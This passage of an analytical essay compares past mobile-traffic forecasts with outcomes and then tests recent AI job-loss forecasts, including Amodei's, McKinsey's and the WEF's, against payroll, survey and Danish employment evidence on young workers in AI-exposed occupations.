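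Traffic is harder to define. *Fifteen years on, how did that 1,000x mobile broadband forecast fare?* (Mallinson, 2026) revisits a consultant's own forecast of a thousandfold increase in mobile data and judges it sort of right. As a rough check, Ericsson's figures imply that traffic in 2025 was about 670 times that of 2011, or about 940 times if home broadband over mobile networks is included. The forecast was therefore about 50 percent too high without such broadband, which hardly anyone had in mind in 2011, and about 6 percent too high with it.

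Traffic forecasts also depend on what people will do with their phones, and Ericsson has erred in both directions. Its 2015 forecast for 2021 was 22 percent too low because 4G spread faster than expected. Its 2019 forecast for 2025 was 10 percent too high. According to IEEE Techblog, Ericsson says this was because new devices and services, including augmented reality, did not arrive or grow as expected. The error is similar to the one in the device forecasts but much smaller, because most of the predicted traffic came from phones people already used and videos they already watched.

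The outcomes in these comparisons are mostly Ericsson's own estimates, which the company sometimes revises. Light Reading's *Ericsson lops exabytes off stats and shows why telcos don't spend* reports that in 2024 Ericsson cut its estimate of monthly traffic in the third quarter of 2023 by tens of exabytes, from more than 140 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Subscription forecasts can be scored more reliably than traffic forecasts because operators' reports provide an outside check.

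The next traffic forecast, from Ericsson (2023), may miss by more. Ericsson expected the average smartphone to use 56 gigabytes a month in 2029, up from 21 in 2023. By 2025 the average had reached only 22, and Ericsson now expects 46 gigabytes in 2032.

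## Present AI job forecasts put through the same steps

Most AI job forecasts from 2025 and 2026 have deadlines in 2030 or later, so nobody can score them yet. But we can already work out what each one claims, what would count as a miss and which way the data are heading. So far there is no sign of a general loss of jobs. In the United States and Denmark, employment has fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but economists disagree about how much of the fall AI has caused.

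### What five forecasts claim

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and drive unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) point out in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that this is one end of a very wide range of forecasts. At the other end, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years.

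The unemployment figure is easy to check because statisticians publish the rate every month. If the rate stays below 10 percent until May 2030, that part of the forecast will have failed. The earliest date in Amodei's window, May 2026, passed without such a rise. A rise alone would prove little, because US unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009 and went higher in spring 2020, both times for reasons unrelated to AI.

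The claim about entry-level jobs is vaguer. No statistical office counts these jobs, though the number of people in their early twenties in office occupations is a usable substitute. "Eliminate" could mean the jobs that machines take over or a net fall in employment. The word "could" is a bigger problem because, read strictly, it makes the claim defensible whatever happens. The forecast is only worth scoring if Amodei meant that the outcome was reasonably likely.

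Anthropic has since published scenarios for the US job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that they cover three levels of disruption and that one in five white-collar jobs could go within four years. Scenarios are harder to score than a single warning because the outcome has to match only one of them.

The newest task-based estimate comes from the McKinsey Global Institute. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million American workers in shrinking occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need to move to new jobs over the next decade. It also forecasts that the economy will create more jobs than automation replaces. The estimate will have missed if the number of workers who needed to move by about 2036 falls outside that range.

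McKinsey's range of 6 million to 16 million workers who need new jobs equals 3.5 to 9.4 percent of today's jobs. In Handel's figures, shrinking occupations lost jobs equal to about 3.9 percent of employment per decade between 1999 and 2018, so McKinsey's range runs from slightly below that pace to almost two and a half times as fast. The comparison is rough, because Handel counted lost jobs and McKinsey counts workers who need new ones. But at the low end, it is hard to see why the change would need what McKinsey calls possibly the largest workforce transformation in US history.

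They expect most of the decline in office support, retail and sales, and transport and logistics. Anyone who extended the existing trend would also have named office work. Transport is a riskier choice because employment there has recently grown much faster than BLS projected. Correctly forecasting a decline there would therefore be better evidence of skill.

The World Economic Forum (2025) expects 170 million new jobs worldwide this decade. As with its earlier editions, no official data can confirm or refute this gross total. eWeek's *New Poll Finds 7 in 10 Americans Fear AI Job Loss* reports another of the Forum's figures, that 40 percent of firms expect to shrink their staff where AI can automate tasks. Someone could check this by surveying the same firms again, but the result wouldn't show how many jobs were lost, because a firm that cuts one clerk out of 5,000 counts as much as one that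 cuts half its staff.

Exposure indices make the weakest claim about jobs. In 2025 the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, put a quarter of the world's workers in occupations at least partly exposed to generative AI. It judged that AI is more likely to transform these jobs than to replace them, according to Greathouse's *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice* (2026). Like other exposure figures, this one does not predict a number of jobs or a date, so no later job count could prove it wrong. Economists can still test whether employment has grown more slowly where exposure is high.

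Reassuring forecasts should be tested the same way. The labour economist Guy Berger is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment. Berger (2026), *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, defines such unemployment as at least as bad as in 2009 to 2013 and lasting longer. That is clearer than most forecasters' definitions. But because the forecast has no deadline, it can never be confirmed, although a long slump could refute it.

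| Forecast | Step | Claim | Deadline | What would count as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Displacement and net employment change | Half of entry-level office jobs gone, unemployment of 10–20% | May 2030 | Unemployment stays below 10%, or young office employment falls by much less than half |
| Ramírez and colleagues | Displacement | 11 million US workers need new jobs | About 2036 | Fewer than 6 million or more than 16 million |
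| World Economic Forum | Jobs gained | 170 million new jobs | 2030 | Nothing that official data can show |
| International Labour Organization | Exposure | One in four workers in an exposed occupation | None | Tests in which AI cannot help with the tasks |
| Berger | Net employment change | No persistent mass unemployment | None | A slump like 2009–13 that lasts longer and comes from AI |

### Young workers in exposed occupations

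The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups using an index of how susceptible each occupation's O\*NET tasks are to automation by language models.

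They found no widespread job loss. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If the most exposed groups had kept pace with the others, every 100 jobs in 2022 would have become about 110. Instead they became about 89, which is 19 percent fewer. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

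The gap comes from hiring. Young people left the most exposed jobs less often than before, and departures fell at least as much there as in the least exposed jobs. Layoff statistics therefore won't show the change, because they don't count jobs that employers never filled.

How people use AI also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to separate occupations where people hand tasks to the AI from those where they work on tasks with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, and this relationship was weaker for older workers. Employment was flat or rising where people use AI as a helper.

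The method behind the headline number changed between versions of the paper. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) put the relative decline at 13 percent in one version and 16 percent in the next, both adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The 19 percent figure is a simple comparison without that adjustment. On the simple measure, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, an increase of 4 percentage points, compared with 6 across the three headline numbers.

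### Other explanations for the gap

Interest rates rose in 2022, technology firms cut back after a hiring boom, and many offices kept remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. All three could have hurt young office workers without any help from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at firms they could follow since 2018:

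| Adjustment | Growth gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference, partly because the occupations that high rates hurt most, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the measure of interest-rate effects uses data from before 2020, so it may not describe office work in 2022 well. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations also changes little.

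Lambert and Schindler found a much larger role for remote work, using online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of young people among new hires. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the different data.

Education is the most serious alternative explanation for the gap. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the remainder is barely distinguishable from chance. After all three adjustments, the remainder is no longer distinguishable from chance. Graduates may be struggling for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, it would hurt graduates in particular, and adjusting for education would hide part of its effect. Exposed jobs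 also declined in occupations with few graduates, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The trends before ChatGPT are also a reason for caution. Relative to the least exposed occupations, employment of young workers in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points from 2018–19 to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points or so of that fall had reversed the pandemic boom by late 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, so a simple return to normal cannot explain them.

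The strongest reason to doubt the 19 percent is that ADP's clients are larger than the average US firm. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP records but 2 points in a large national survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists' own summary, attributes part of the discrepancy to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. For the country as a whole, the direction is probably right, but the size is probably too large.

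### The graduates of 2026

One warning can already be checked. Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, worried that the 2026 graduates could push graduate unemployment to its highest rate in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using Current Population Survey data for June, July and August. They found that unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree.

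Fairlie and Wu also counted people who had stopped looking for work but still wanted a job. Including them raised the graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026. Fink's warning was therefore wrong for its first summer, though the survey is small enough to miss a modest effect.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, is less reassuring. It compares college subjects and finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent for graduates of the most exposed subjects. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors. The two results are fairly consistent, because an accounting graduate who works in a shop counts as employed, and a problem in a few subjects can be missed in an average for all graduates.

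### Danish firms that use chatbots

Exposure indices show where AI might be useful, but not which employers use it. To measure actual use, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, including software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers. Their second survey, in late 2024, reached 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, so the researchers could compare chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared.

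They found no effect on earnings or hours, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2 percent up to December 2024. This was also true of daily users and of those who reported large productivity gains. Eighty-five percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. Among users at workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking the AI's output.

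Young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but the drop was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. This is the best evidence so far against AI as the main cause of the decline.

AI could still have reduced hiring in two ways. A firm may hold back on hiring because it expects AI to do the work soon, even if it has not adopted any. Or firms that use AI may take customers from those that don't, so that both hire fewer people than before. Comparing the two groups would miss the first effect and could miss the second. The records also end in 2024, before AI agents came into wide use, so they provide little evidence about the tools firms have now.

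### Missing jobs and lost jobs

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, measured how much the mix of occupations across the whole labour market changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Writing for Brookings, they described the result as broad stability. The Lab's October 2026 analysis again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

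This is consistent with the payroll records. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the exposed occupations in 2022. A 19 percent shortfall among those in exposed occupations is about 1 percent of all jobs, which is easy to miss in the occupational mix. If firms hire experienced people instead of beginners for the same occupation, the mix does not change.

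In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a research group, and RAISE US reported a larger shortfall. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

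About half of the 1.5 million is therefore an actual fall in employment, and the rest is expected growth that did not happen. The second part depends heavily on the trend line. If expected white-collar job growth were 0.2 percentage points a year lower than the past rate, for example because the population is ageing, the shortfall would be nearly a third smaller. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Their finding that the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off, matches the ADP records.

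In the summer of 2026, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,250 American workers for Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross. About 3 percent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, 6 percent had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent had received a promotion they connected with AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026).

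None of the survey's respondents was jobless (Dixon 2026), so it misses the people most likely to have suffered, as well as graduates whom nobody hired. On the other hand, workers often don't know why they lost a job, and a question that mentions AI may prompt them to blame it. Another 3 to 4 percent were unsure.

Displacement is as hard to count now as it was ten years ago, and other estimates suggest that Dixon's 3 percent is too high. *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which only 1 percent of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the reason. If both figures held over the same period, there would have been three layoffs for every worker in the country. Applied to everyone on a US payroll, 3 percent would mean nearly 5 million lost jobs, while one estimate that eWeek reports put AI-related cuts in 2025 at 76,440.

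### Does the old record still apply?

One reason for caution about job forecasts is the difference between tasks and jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* cites the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that must be done together. The article also recalls that in 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to do any human work within 20 years. Those machines never arrived, so his forecast can't show what happens to jobs when they do. Radiology is a better precedent because radiologists stayed on after the software arrived.

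Forecasters also still tend to leave out demand. Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, points out that software developers' share of the US labour force is near a record high, although they write less and less of their own code. They now decide what the AI should write, check its code and fit that code into products. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who have jobs is also near a record high. Neither figure rules out harm to beginners, because both combine them with experienced workers.

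Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, which is one reason to think the old record no longer applies. In Denmark, about 40 percent of workers in the exposed occupations had used a chatbot at work even where their employer did not encourage it. A firm that wanted a driverless truck in 2016 had to wait for someone to build one, but it can start using a chatbot the same day. This removes much of the delay between the arrival of a capable machine and its use, but the Danish records show that it does not remove the delay between use and job losses.

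AI has also advanced faster than expected. It began proving important theorems about 40 years before the date by which researchers in the 2016 survey gave it even odds of doing so. On one test of software engineering, scores rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. There is therefore less reason than before to trust arguments that an occupation is safe because machines can't do some part of it. But the job forecasts of the 2010s mostly failed at a step later than judging what machines can do, and better machines don't by themselves correct that error.

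Agents are the most important difference. Older software did one part of a job, and a person had to connect it with the rest. Agents such as Codex and Claude Code, which write software, can complete a whole assignment. In a survey by Epoch AI, one in five workers said AI now does all or nearly all of some task they used to give to a colleague or contractor, most often data analysis. Contractors are not on a firm's payroll, so the ADP records would not show work they have lost.

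Agents matter because extra demand protects jobs only while people still do part of the work, as nineteenth-century weavers did. If AI takes over 99 percent of the labour in making a product, sales must grow a hundredfold to keep employment the same. New tasks can also keep people employed, as they have for software developers, but only if people do them better or more cheaply than AI. Smith thinks people may continue to do so, but many of the technology workers he describes expect AI to take over the new tasks too.

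The forecasts of the 2010s can't settle that disagreement, because none of them concerned a technology that could do almost all of an office job. They are still a good reason to expect smaller job losses by around 2030 than the boldest forecasts predict, since firms need time to reorganise even when the tools are ready. They are a much weaker guide to the late 2030s. They also give little reason to dismiss the declines already under way in entry-level office work and call centres.

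### A checklist for the next forecast

A reader who meets a new number can ask six questions before the deadline arrives. Amodei's forecast shows how they work:

| Question | Answer for Amodei's forecast |
|---|---|
| Is it about what machines can do, or about jobs? | Jobs |
| Does it give a number, a group and a date? | A number and a date, but "entry-level" is vague |
| How much faster than the present trend would change have to be? | More than four times as fast |
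| How often has a change of that size happened? | Very rarely in large occupations |
| Does it allow for extra demand and new tasks? | Only if they absorb few of the people displaced |
| Could it come true for another reason? | Yes, in a recession |

The third answer comes from the ADP records, in which young workers' employment in the exposed occupations has fallen by about 3 percent a year since November 2022. To reach half its 2022 level by May 2030, employment would have to fall by about 14 percent a year from June 2026.

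The fourth answer is less damaging than it seems. Handel's base rates describe whole occupations, which shrink slowly because people stay in them for decades, whereas the group of workers aged 22 to 25 is completely replaced every four years. If employers halved their hiring of people that age, the number in work would fall by about half within four years, even with no layoffs.

The two parts of the forecast don't fit together well, however. Young workers in exposed occupations were less than 6 percent of the ADP workforce in 2022. If half of them lost their jobs and found no other work, unemployment would rise by less than 3 percentage points. Even with a broader definition of entry-level work, unemployment of 10 to 20 percent would probably require heavy job losses among experienced workers too, and the payroll records show none so far. A halving of entry-level office jobs by 2030 is therefore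 unlikely but possible, and AI-driven unemployment above 10 percent is even less likely. If entry-level jobs are on course to halve, the ADP records should show a fall of around 14 percent in a single year by mid-2027.
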